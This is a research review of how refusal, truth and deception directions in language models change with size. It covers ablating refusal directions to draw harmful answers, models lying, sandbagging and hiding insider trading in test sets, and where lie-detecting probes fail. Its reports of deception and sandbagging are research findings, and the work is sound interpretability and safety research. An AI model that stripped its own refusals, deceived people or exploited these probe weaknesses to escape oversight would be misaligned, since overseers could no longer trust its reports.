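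The candidate refusal directions also differed in how well they steered the model. The two based on the model's output needed the smallest intervention. One of the probes distinguished refusals from wrong answers as well as any other candidate but had the least effect on the model's behavior, so a direction that detects refusal well may still steer it poorly.

However, strong pushes along the different directions had similar effects. A large enough push made the model start with refusal wording on nearly every question it would have answered wrongly, but it actually refused only about 30% of those questions and answered the rest. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals at about the same rate. So these directions mostly control the first word of the reply, and finding several of them is weak evidence of how many dimensions the decision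 to refuse takes up. A comparison of model sizes has to use the same method at each size, and even then the number of dimensions found may partly reflect the method.

### Residual-stream width or refusal training

Wollschläger and colleagues attribute the larger cones to the extra room in a wider residual stream, which has 1,536 coordinates in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model.

Five perpendicular directions use only five of 1,536 dimensions, or about 0.3%, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the limit. Width could still matter through interference. Two random vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 0.026 at a width of 1,536 and 0.014 at 5,120. If features were random vectors, ablating one direction would also remove a little of everything else the model represents, and it would remove less in a wider model. Since the search penalises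 directions that disturb harmless answers, it would then have more acceptable candidates in a wider model. But the overlap is small at both widths, and real features are not random vectors. The four models also differ in total parameters and possibly in training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of width.

Refusal training is another possible explanation. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) investigated why refusal takes up so few dimensions in a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each training step on an example refusal pushes the model's final activation towards the output vector of the correct first token. If every example refusal begins with "I'm sorry", these pushes go in roughly the same direction, and the activations for refusals end up close to a single line.

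Labunets measures this with the stable rank, a way of counting how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses. Put the vectors into the rows of a matrix M. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … describe how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular axes, with the longest first, and the stable rank is

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

It is 1 if all the rows lie along one line and n if they extend equally along n axes. For a matrix that records the first token of each example refusal, the formula becomes very simple:

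sr = 1 / f

Here f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token. If f is 80%, the stable rank is 1.25. If refusals are split evenly among ten first tokens, it is 10. The formula doesn't include the width of the residual stream.

This result concerns the training examples, and the layers between the output and the middle of the network could distort it, so Labunets also measured the stable rank of the activations and of the changes that training makes to them. With more varied openings, both had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single difference-in-means direction removed less of the refusal. The pattern held in the existing model and when he fine-tuned it on synthetic refusals. Varying the openings is therefore an easy way for developers who publish their weights to make refusals harder to remove. The results also show that training can change how many dimensions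 refusal takes up while the width stays the same. But Labunets tested only one model size, so they can't show that training makes the larger Qwen 2.5 models different.

If training matters this much, a comparison within one family is fair only when the smaller and larger models have learned to refuse in the same way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a rough check in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the style of every refusal, for example whether it apologised, condemned the request or offered an alternative. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B refused in almost the same style, differing by an average of 2.4 percentage points per feature. Qwen3 8B and 32B differed by 8.7 points on average, and the share of refusals with an apology rose from 14% in the 8B model to 61% in the 32B model.

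So the behaviour that a refusal direction is supposed to control can change with model size, at least in Qwen3. The formula from Labunets gives a rough idea of how much this might matter. If every apology comes at the start of the refusal and all other refusals open with one other token, the most common opening would account for 86% of refusals in the 8B model and 61% in the 32B, and the stable rank would rise from 1.16 to 1.64. Both assumptions are crude, and what the models write is only a guide to what they were trained on. But this difference in openings would make refusal harder to capture in one direction in the larger model, even if width had no effect.

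### A second test, in Qwen3

Qwen3 is also the family in the other comparison of sizes. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, a workshop paper that presents its analysis as an early step, ablated one, three and five directions in four Qwen3 models. These are the percentages of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer:

| Model | No intervention | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
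|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

A single direction becomes much less effective as the models grow. The ordinary difference-in-means direction shows the same decline, from 80% in the smallest model to 6% in the largest, so the decline isn't a quirk of the method. Winninger concludes that refusal takes up several dimensions in the larger models. The results for the 8B model support this, because three directions do far better there than one.

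Ablating five directions still leaves most of the 14B model's refusals in place, so either refusal takes up many more than five dimensions there or a small fixed set of directions is the wrong description. Ablation also lowered this model's score on a general-knowledge test. Winninger could not explain the drop and thinks it might be a limitation of the method. In the 1.7B model, even ablating random directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%, so part of the 73% in the table probably has nothing to do with refusal in particular.

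Results from older Qwen models make it hard to attribute the decline to size alone. In the same study, ablating the difference-in-means direction gave 65% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 7% in Qwen3 8B, which are nearly the same size. Wollschläger and colleagues got 76% with one direction in Qwen 2.5 14B, and Arditi and colleagues got a similar figure with the original Qwen 72B. These studies used different prompts and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 76% and 6%.

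One difference is that Qwen3 models can write a long chain of thought before they answer, and a single direction is known to be less reliable in reasoning models. But the 1.7B and 4B models reason too, and one direction still removes many of their refusals. In the larger Qwen3 models, refusal may depend more on what happens during the reasoning. Winninger took the directions from the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, so the experiment would not have detected this. Testing this guess would require the same measurements at several points in the chain of thought.

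Winninger's directions also don't form a concept cone, in which every direction should induce refusal as well as remove it. In Qwen3 8B, adding the main direction to harmless requests induced refusal. Adding the second did so for some requests but soon made the output meaningless, and the other three had little or no effect. When Winninger ran the cone search of Wollschläger and colleagues on the 8B model, the rate of harmful answers rose only from 23% with one dimension to 34% with five. He did not have the computing power to run it on the 14B model, the size at which the two families differ most.

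A July 2026 study of 24 open models found that refusal is spread widely across layers, especially in mixture-of-experts models with about a trillion parameters. This doesn't show that refusal takes up more dimensions within a layer, since a model could have either property without the other. The largest model in which Wollschläger and colleagues looked for a cone has 14 billion parameters, about one seventieth the size of the trillion-parameter models.

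## Truth directions and how they generalise as models grow

Research on truth more often tests whether a probe trained on one set of statements can classify a different set, whereas experiments on refusal mostly test whether a direction can switch a behaviour on or off. If a probe fails outside its training topic, it has probably picked up something specific to that topic, such as which cities are in which countries. It is more likely to have found truth, or something close to it, if it also works on new topics and new kinds of sentence. Probes generalise better in larger models, but the evidence stops at 70 billion parameters and covers plain factual statements much better than lies.

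### True and false statements in Llama 2

For their 2023 study, Marks and Tegmark wanted statements simple enough that a 13-billion-parameter model would probably know whether they were true. They built most of them from templates:

| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) | 1,496 |
| Spanish vocabulary | The Spanish word "imaginar" means "to imagine". (true) | 354 |
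| Negations of both | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". (true) | 1,496 and 354 |
| Number comparisons | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. (true) | 1,980 with "larger", 1,980 with "smaller" |
| Two city statements joined by "and" or "or" | It is the case both that … and that … | 1,500 each |

They also adapted three messier datasets from other researchers, in which some claims are ambiguous. In one of them, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is labelled true.

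They then trained three kinds of probe on some of the datasets and tested them on others, in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Two of the probes, logistic regression and the difference in means, need a true or false label for every training statement. The third, contrast-consistent search, needs only pairs of opposite statements, such as a statement about a city and its negation. It looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart.

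Probes transferred better between datasets in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements correctly. The two datasets share almost no words, so these probes can't have relied on vocabulary.

Truth probes might have relied on how probable a text is, since true statements tend to be more probable than false ones. To control for this, Marks and Tegmark built a direction from likely and unlikely text, using 10,000 snippets that ended in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. This direction did worse than chance as a truth probe on some datasets. Negated statements show how that can happen, since "France" is a likely ending for a sentence about where Paris is, but it makes "The city of Paris is not in …" false.

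The control is less reassuring for the steering experiments. In the original LLaMA 13B, the predecessor of the Llama 2 model, the difference-in-means direction from city statements scored 0.72 at making the model treat false statements as true, where 1 would match real truths. The direction from the likelihood snippets scored 0.61. At making the model treat true statements as false, the city direction scored 1.28 and the likelihood direction 0.60. Steering along a "truth" direction may therefore work partly by pushing the model towards probable text, though that clearly doesn't explain the whole effect.

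Adding negated city statements to the training data raised the first score from 0.72 to 0.95 and the second from 1.28 to 1.41. The strongest intervention changed the model's answer from "true", with an average probability of 77%, to "false", with 92%.

Marks and Tegmark's results also suggest that where a model carries information about a statement's truth changes with size. In the 7B and 13B models, the punctuation mark at the end of the statement carried this information. In the 70B model, this was true for the city statements but not for the Spanish vocabulary. Most later studies read the activations at that last token in models of every size, so they may understate what the largest models represent.

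### How negation reverses a probe

A probe trained only on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", often fails on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Japan". Sometimes it gives false negated statements higher scores than true ones. In LLaMA 13B, Marks and Tegmark compared the vectors from the average false statement to the average true one. The vectors for city statements and for negated city statements were roughly perpendicular, and those for "larger than" and "smaller than" pointed in nearly opposite directions.

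This has several possible explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only directions for features that correlate with truth in particular datasets. It might have a separate truth direction for each kind of statement. Or it might have one truth direction alongside other features that correlate positively with truth in some datasets and negatively in others. Marks and Tegmark favoured the last explanation, partly because training on statements together with their negations gave directions with stronger causal effects.

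Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave this explanation a precise form. They approximate the activation a of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τg + τpf

Here μ is the average activation over the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the general truth direction, which always points from false to true. The vector f points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

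Suppose g = (1, 0) and f = (0, 2). A probe trained on affirmative statements alone finds the direction g + f = (1, 2), because that is what separates true from false in its training data. The table shows the score it gives to four statements, measured from the dataset average:

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 |
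| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe classifies the affirmative statements perfectly and gets both negated ones wrong, so its AUROC on negated statements is 0. In general, a true negated statement gets the score

(g − f)·(g + f) = |g|² − |f|²

and a false one gets the same number with the opposite sign. The ranking is therefore backwards whenever f is longer than g. If the two are equally long, all negated statements get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. If g is longer, the probe transfers correctly. Real activations also vary for other reasons, so real AUROCs change more gradually.

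The formula also shows why adding negated statements to the training data helps. The average of the two true statements in the table is (1, 0) and the average of the two false ones is (−1, 0). The flipping part cancels in both averages, so the difference in means is parallel to g.

Bürger and colleagues estimated g and f in Llama 3 8B from statements on five topics and tested them on a sixth, holding out each topic in turn. The AUROC along g was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC along f was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula predicts.

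To look for further dimensions, they averaged the activations of the true statements and the false statements separately in each dataset, which removes variation unrelated to truth. Two dimensions accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variation, but the same two account for only about 10% in the raw activations. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", and statements in German, did not produce a third large dimension. When the team removed these two dimensions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. So there are also features that correlate with truth within a single topic.

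Bürger and colleagues found a similar two-dimensional pattern in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Unlike the refusal cones, the truth subspace shows no sign of gaining dimensions between 7 and 27 billion parameters. But the statements they tested were simple, and they claim only that the subspace has at least two dimensions.

A truth direction can also transfer to a new topic when the classifier's threshold does not. The team's classifier, which uses g plus a correction for polarity, labelled about 94% of statements on unseen topics correctly, as did logistic regression. On cities, the team's classifier made roughly 200 mistakes, nearly all of them false statements labelled true, although g separated true from false statements about cities perfectly.

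### How the layer changes the answer

Marks and Tegmark noticed that the mismatch between affirmative and negated statements depends on layer depth. In the early layers of Llama 2 13B, the false-to-true vectors for city statements and their negations pointed in opposite directions. In later layers they became perpendicular, and later still they aligned.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined how truth probes generalise at each layer of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the 8B model, a probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on other affirmative city statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, it classified both kinds well.

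The toy example explains the pattern if the lengths of g and f change with depth. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variation that each direction accounts for. In the formula, this share is proportional to the direction's squared length. At layer 7 the flipping direction accounted for about 0.38 and the general one for about 0.1, so f was roughly twice as long as g, as in the example. At layer 12 both were at about 0.33. By layer 16 the general direction accounted for more than the flipping one, whose share was falling.

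Layer 12 is also where Bürger and colleagues took their activations from Llama 3 8B, because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing and not a fixed property of how it represents truth. Their conclusion seems right for the balance between the directions, which makes a probe fail on negation, but it doesn't make g any less real, because g persists into the later layers.

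Like most studies of directions, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probes did best in the middle layers, in every model and dataset it tested. But the best layer varies with the task. Probes for simple facts work in early layers, while probes for arithmetic work only in much later ones.

Truth directions also depend on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared the bare statement with a version that first asks whether it is correct. For simple facts, the two versions gave almost perpendicular truth directions in the early and middle layers, while different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Including the question also helped probes transfer between some tasks. At layer 25 of the 8B model, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts without the question and 1.0 with it.

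### Where transfer still fails

To see how far a truth direction extends, Poulis and colleagues built a ladder of tasks that need more and more steps:

| Task | What the statement requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts | It is the case both that … and that … |
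| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: … |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 … are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … |
| A1 to A3 | Arithmetic with one, two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |

In the later layers of the 8B model, the F0 probe transferred well to F1, F2 and F3. It did much worse on F4 and F5, although these use the same knowledge about cities. Training on the harder F3 task did not help, as the resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, barely above guessing. A probe trained on F4 itself reached 0.82. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the count was right, along a direction that training on F3 does not find.

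Probes become much less accurate when the task goes from two cities to three, even if they are trained on the three-city task. With two cities, the model can check each one separately without keeping a count, which is probably why F3 behaves like F2. With three, it has to count. Accuracy also fell in arithmetic, where a probe trained on one-step sums did well on them, but worse on two-step expressions and worse again on three-step ones. A probe trained on two-step expressions had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-step ones.

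Two limits of the experiment make this harder to interpret. Longer tasks have longer statements, so length and difficulty rise together. Poulis and colleagues also didn't check whether the models could answer the questions. If an 8B model can't evaluate a three-step expression without writing out the steps, the probe fails because the model's activations don't encode whether the statement is true. A larger model that can evaluate the expression might encode this clearly. Transfer to the harder factual tasks stayed low in all four models tested, regardless of size, but the models ranged only from 2 to 9 billion parameters.

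Truth probes can also fail when the facts are no more complex. According to Poulis and colleagues' review of earlier work, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) corrupted the input statements instead of making them harder, and it too found truth probes more fragile than earlier research had assumed.

### What improves with size

A probe may do better on new data in a larger model because the model knows more of the facts, because its activations separate true from false statements more cleanly, or because a single direction covers more topics and kinds of sentence. The most useful comparison for telling these apart comes from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The facts are identical in training and testing, so a failure can't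 come from missing knowledge. These are the numbers of topics on which transfer succeeded:

| Model | Topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 6 |

Transfer improves with size within both generations of Llama. It also improves between generations at nearly the same size, from 0 topics in the 7B model to 4 in the 8B, so training matters at least as much as the number of parameters. Bao and colleagues describe the trend as one of general capability. From Llama 2 13B chat upwards, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well, which suggests that the remaining differences come from the models rather than the choice of probe.

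"Success" here only means an AUROC above 0.5, so a probe that scored 0.55 would count as a success but be useless in practice. The choice of layer could also account for part of the trend. Bao and colleagues read each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found the general and the flipping directions equally strong, and where the formula predicts transfer close to chance. The same model might have succeeded on all six topics if it had been read four layers higher. The 70B model may have a more general truth direction, or it may reach the same stage relatively earlier in the network. Telling these apart would require scanning every layer of both models.

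The comparison still supports the idea that one direction covers more kinds of sentence in larger models, at least for negation. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary in Llama 2 is weaker evidence that the same holds across topics, because the 7B model may not have learned all the Spanish words.

There is much less evidence that truth becomes more linearly readable as models grow. For simple facts, it is already almost perfectly readable in small models. Bao and colleagues got an AUROC of 1.0 for statements about animals in Llama 3.1 8B, so a 70B model couldn't score higher. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.58. Counting and multi-step arithmetic leave room for improvement, but the study that used them included no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

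Larger models almost certainly know more facts, but these experiments are poor evidence of that because the researchers chose facts the models would know. This matters when someone uses a truth probe to check claims that are hard to verify. A probe can at best detect what the model represents as true, and Bao and colleagues suspect that it actually detects an overlap between facts and widely held beliefs. A probe on a larger model would then give better verdicts mainly because the model is right more often, even if its truth direction were no better.

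None of these comparisons includes a model with more than 70 billion parameters. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open whether more capable models, such as GPT-4, have a consistent truth direction. A year later, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) used ten truthfulness datasets, but its largest model was Llama 3.3 70B. There appears to be no published study of probes for factual truth in a larger model, although the largest open models have about 14 times as many parameters.

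### The truth of a statement and the honesty of a speaker

In most of these experiments, the model reads a statement that someone else wrote, which is different from telling a lie. Bao and colleagues follow the definition that an answer is a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one, so a sincere mistake is not a lie. Marks and Tegmark exclude dishonesty and compliance from their definition of truth. For example, if a user asks for a wrong answer and the model says Paris is in Egypt, the statement is false even though the model complied.

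A truth probe can therefore catch lies only where lying and saying something false coincide, as they did in the role-plays Bürger and colleagues used to test their classifier. In one, an estate agent who knows about a termite problem tells the buyer there is none. The classifier, trained only on simple facts, got 94% of the 104 clear-cut replies (out of 208 generated) right in Llama 3 8B, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Its accuracy was 59% on 18 ambiguous lies.

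Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested cases where the two come apart, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained probes on five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. They then tried two datasets about lying:

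- For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, this counted as a lie.
- For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A false statement then met the user's expectations, and a true one counted as a lie.

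On both datasets the AUROC was only about 0.55. Conversely, a probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below chance. This is probably because its training labels counted true statements as lies, and some of that reversal transferred to ordinary facts.

The labels are open to dispute. A model that changes its answer after a mathematician disagrees may have changed its estimate of what is correct, which wouldn't be a lie. Its first answer may also have been wrong, so the "lie" could be the true answer. Low scores on these datasets are therefore partly to be expected from a probe that tracks the truth of statements.

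When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it did well on each of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But a probe can do well on every dataset without any shared feature. Suppose true and false factual statements sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and honest and sycophantic answers at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) classifies both kinds perfectly, although the model represents them separately. Ying and colleagues also report that steering along their general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one domain improved them. This is consistent with the model not using the general direction, even though a probe can classify with it.

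They also compared directions in a way that matters for any comparison across sizes. Ordinary cosine similarity weighs every dimension equally, but the activations vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. They used a version that weights each dimension by how much the data vary along it:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The vectors u and v are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. If u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. But if the data have variance 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, the cosine similarity weighted by Σ is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98, because the two probes give nearly the same scores on those data. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Larger models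 are wider and may have more dimensions along which the data vary little, so low ordinary cosines between their probes can be misleading.

Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models made from them. Probes trained on ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 8B and Llama 70B, but only 0.59 in the 8B chat model and 0.62 in the 70B. Chat training seems to make models represent sycophantic answers less like other kinds of falsehood, and the drop in AUROC was only slightly smaller in the 70B model, which is almost nine times larger.

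## How well probes detect deception in models of different sizes

A truth probe detects a lie only when the lie is also an ordinary false statement. To detect lying itself, researchers train probes on activations recorded while a model has been instructed to deceive. These deception probes tend to work better in larger open models, at least on lies that a prompt asks for. But much of the gain comes below about 35 billion parameters, and probe performance can differ more between two models of the same size than between a small model and a very large one.

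### The Apollo probe on Llama 3.3 70B

Most later studies start from the 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The team trained the probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Each training example pairs a system prompt calling for honesty or deception with a simple factual statement missing its last five words. For instance, "The chemical element with the symbol Au is gold" would become "The chemical element with".

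The two halves of a training pair share the same statement, so only the instruction can make their activations differ. The statement is cut off before its ending, so it isn't yet true or false. A probe that separates the two halves could be detecting a plan to mislead or just a trace of the instruction.

The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the last five tokens of the shortened statement, at layer 22 of 80, a little over a quarter of the way up the network. To judge a whole reply, it scores every token and takes the average:

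score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

sᵢ is the probe's output at token i, and n is the number of tokens in the reply. Averaging reduces noise, but it also makes short lies harder to detect. If 10 tokens of a 200-token reply contain the lie and score 1 while the rest score 0, the reply scores 0.05.

Apollo also tried the difference in means and features from sparse autoencoders, but logistic regression did best, according to the summary in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). The test data were quite unlike the training statements. In one set the model plays a character with a reason to lie, in another it hides insider trading, and in a third it deliberately does badly on safety tests (sandbagging). AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

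At a 1% false positive rate, the share of lies the probe caught in the roleplaying set fell from the headline figure of 96% to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on whole replies instead of pooled tokens. The set contains 203 deceptive replies, so the probe would catch about 149 of them instead of 195.

The threshold based on tokens was too low, probably because some replies were short. This is surprising because single tokens vary more than averages do, so the top 1% of tokens should score higher than the top 1% of replies. Suppose 98 of 100 honest replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and the other two have 5 tokens each, all scoring 0.9. The short replies supply only 10 of the 9,810 tokens, about 0.1%, so the 99th percentile of the tokens is 0.1. A threshold just above 0.1 would flag both short replies, which is 2% of honest replies instead of the intended 1%.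 Keeping to 1% would require a threshold of about 0.9, and many lies score less than that.

The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable, and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught.

### Arguments for wrong answers

The Apollo result comes from a single model, so it can't show whether size matters. In *Caught in the Act*, Gerard Boxo and colleagues compared four Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They also included two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek made by training small models on the output of its much larger R1.

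They studied a more demanding kind of deception than false answers to trivia questions. They took multiple-choice questions on subjects such as business ethics, nutrition and US foreign policy, and asked each model to write a persuasive argument for a given answer. Arguments for wrong answers counted as deceptive. After a second language model filtered out arguments that didn't follow the prompt, they trained a logistic regression on the activations at the last token.

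The probe did no better than chance at 1.5 billion parameters, stayed under 70% accuracy below 3 billion, and reached 70 to 80% on the ordinary 7B and 14B models. It reached about 90% on the 7B reasoning model, higher than on an ordinary model with twice as many parameters, so training made at least as much difference as size in this comparison. The best layer was about two thirds of the way up each model, much higher than the layer Apollo read in Llama.

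Part of the trend may come from differences in the models' arguments rather than in their activations. Another model judged 66.5% of the 1.5B model's arguments deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. When a small model argues weakly for the wrong answer, or drifts towards the right one, there is less deception for a probe to detect. The filter should remove the worst cases, but the remaining arguments are probably still less clearly deceptive than those of a larger model.

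Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions that probes could use to detect deception. They trained a probe, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3B model and nearly 100 in both the 14B model and the 7B reasoning model.

The researchers suspect that a wider residual stream is a key reason why probes do better in larger models. Width can't fully explain how many directions must be removed to bring a probe's accuracy down to 50%, because the 7B reasoning model has a narrower stream than the 14B model and needed about as many rounds of removal. A simpler explanation is that both models started from a high accuracy, and it takes more removals to reach 50% from 90% than from 65%. After the best direction is removed from a large model, a new probe can still detect deception, so a single-direction probe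 misses a lot of usable information.

### Twelve models, and several layers at once

In *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) tested linear probes on 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a correlation of 0.81.

The models span about two and a half orders of magnitude in size, so the trend amounts to a rise in AUROC of roughly 13% from the smallest to the largest. If the trend continued, going from 176 billion to a trillion parameters would add about 4% more, but it has to flatten at some point because AUROC can't exceed 1. A correlation of 0.81 means that parameter count accounts for about two thirds of the variation between models (0.81² ≈ 0.66).

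The study also found that single-layer probes are fragile. The best layer varies across models and tasks, and these probes fail completely on some kinds of deception. The direction that marks deception rotates gradually from one layer to the next. Combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 29%, to 0.953, on a test about hiding insider trading, and by 78%, to 0.91, on a test called harm-pressure knowledge. Both tests come from Liars' Bench, a collection of test sets for lie detectors. If the gains are relative to single-layer probes on the same tests, those probes scored about 0.74 and 0.51.

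The two gains probably have different causes. Suppose a probe's scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Averaging k layers with independent noise leaves the distance between the centres unchanged but shrinks the noise, so d grows by a factor of √k. Starting from 0.74, two such layers give 0.82, four give 0.90 and seven give about 0.95. Real layers share much of their noise because each one adds to the same stream, so it would take more of them. Even so, noise reduction alone could explain the insider-trading result.

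Averaging out noise across layers can't explain a rise from 0.51 to 0.91, because that would take thousands of independent layers. More likely, the single-layer probe read a layer where the useful direction had already rotated away from the one the probe learned, while other layers still carried the information. In any comparison of model sizes that probes one layer per model, a low score may therefore only mean that the researchers picked the wrong layer.

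The harm-pressure tests also have doubtful labels. They count a model as lying if it answers a neutral question correctly but gives a wrong answer when the question has a harmful framing. Cooney and colleagues had another model check a closely related set, harm-pressure choice, on the samples from Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If every disagreement were a mislabelled reply, a perfect lie detector would score only about 0.77 on that set. The combined probe scored 0.909, which would then mean that it picks up something other than lying. However, some of the labels may be right even where the official answer is mistaken, because whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model believes.

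### Prompted lies in models up to a trillion parameters

Cooney and colleagues tested deception detectors on the widest range of model sizes, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Earlier, a team at Anthropic had found that probes like Apollo's did poorly on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a capable closed model. With only one model, it is unclear whether its capability or something else about it was the cause.

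Varied Deception is a test set built from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Claude Opus 4.6 first removed questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. Each model then answered the remaining questions under a neutral prompt, and only those it got right were kept, as evidence that it knew the answer. The model then answered each of these questions twice more, once under a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once under a prompt that led it to lie, for example through pressure, a role to play or a direct order. The set has about 5,000 samples and 64 prompts of each kind. Half the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

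The study compares four detectors:

- The Apollo probe, retrained for each model.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which Cooney and colleagues designed. After the reply, they ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activations at its yes or no. The training conversations are about which country a city is in. In some the model is honest, in others it lies and then confesses, and in the rest it lies and then denies it.
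- The unrelated-questions classifier, which reads no activations. It asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the reply, records how much more probable "yes" is than "no" for each, and trains a logistic regression on those 50 numbers.
- A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's chain of thought and its answer but not the system prompt, and rates from 0 to 10 how sure it is that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.

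For the first three, the team set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of replies to everyday instructions. They also used a separate batch of Varied Deception to choose the layer and type of classifier for each model. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it somewhat inflates the scores, because someone trying to catch an unknown kind of lie has no labelled examples of it to tune on.

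The results are balanced accuracies. If a detector passes 99% of the honest answers in the test, as it does on everyday replies, the share of lies it catches is

true positive rate = 2 × balanced accuracy − 0.99

The Apollo probe's median score of 0.84 then corresponds to catching 69% of the lies, and a score of 0.95 to catching 91%. Its worst score, 0.64 on Qwen3 4B, corresponds to catching only 29%.

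All four detectors tend to be more accurate on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues measured this with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings agree exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Across the 31 models with a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ρ between the index and a detector's accuracy is 0.41 for the unrelated questions, a little above 0.5 for both activation probes, and 0.71 for the judge.

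The 0.71 probably overstates how much easier it gets to detect lies by reading a model's reasoning. The judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on four older models that answer without writing out a chain of thought (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and the two Gemma 3 models), but 0.85 on Qwen3 4B, which does write one. The jump therefore comes largely from whether a model writes out any reasoning for the judge to read.

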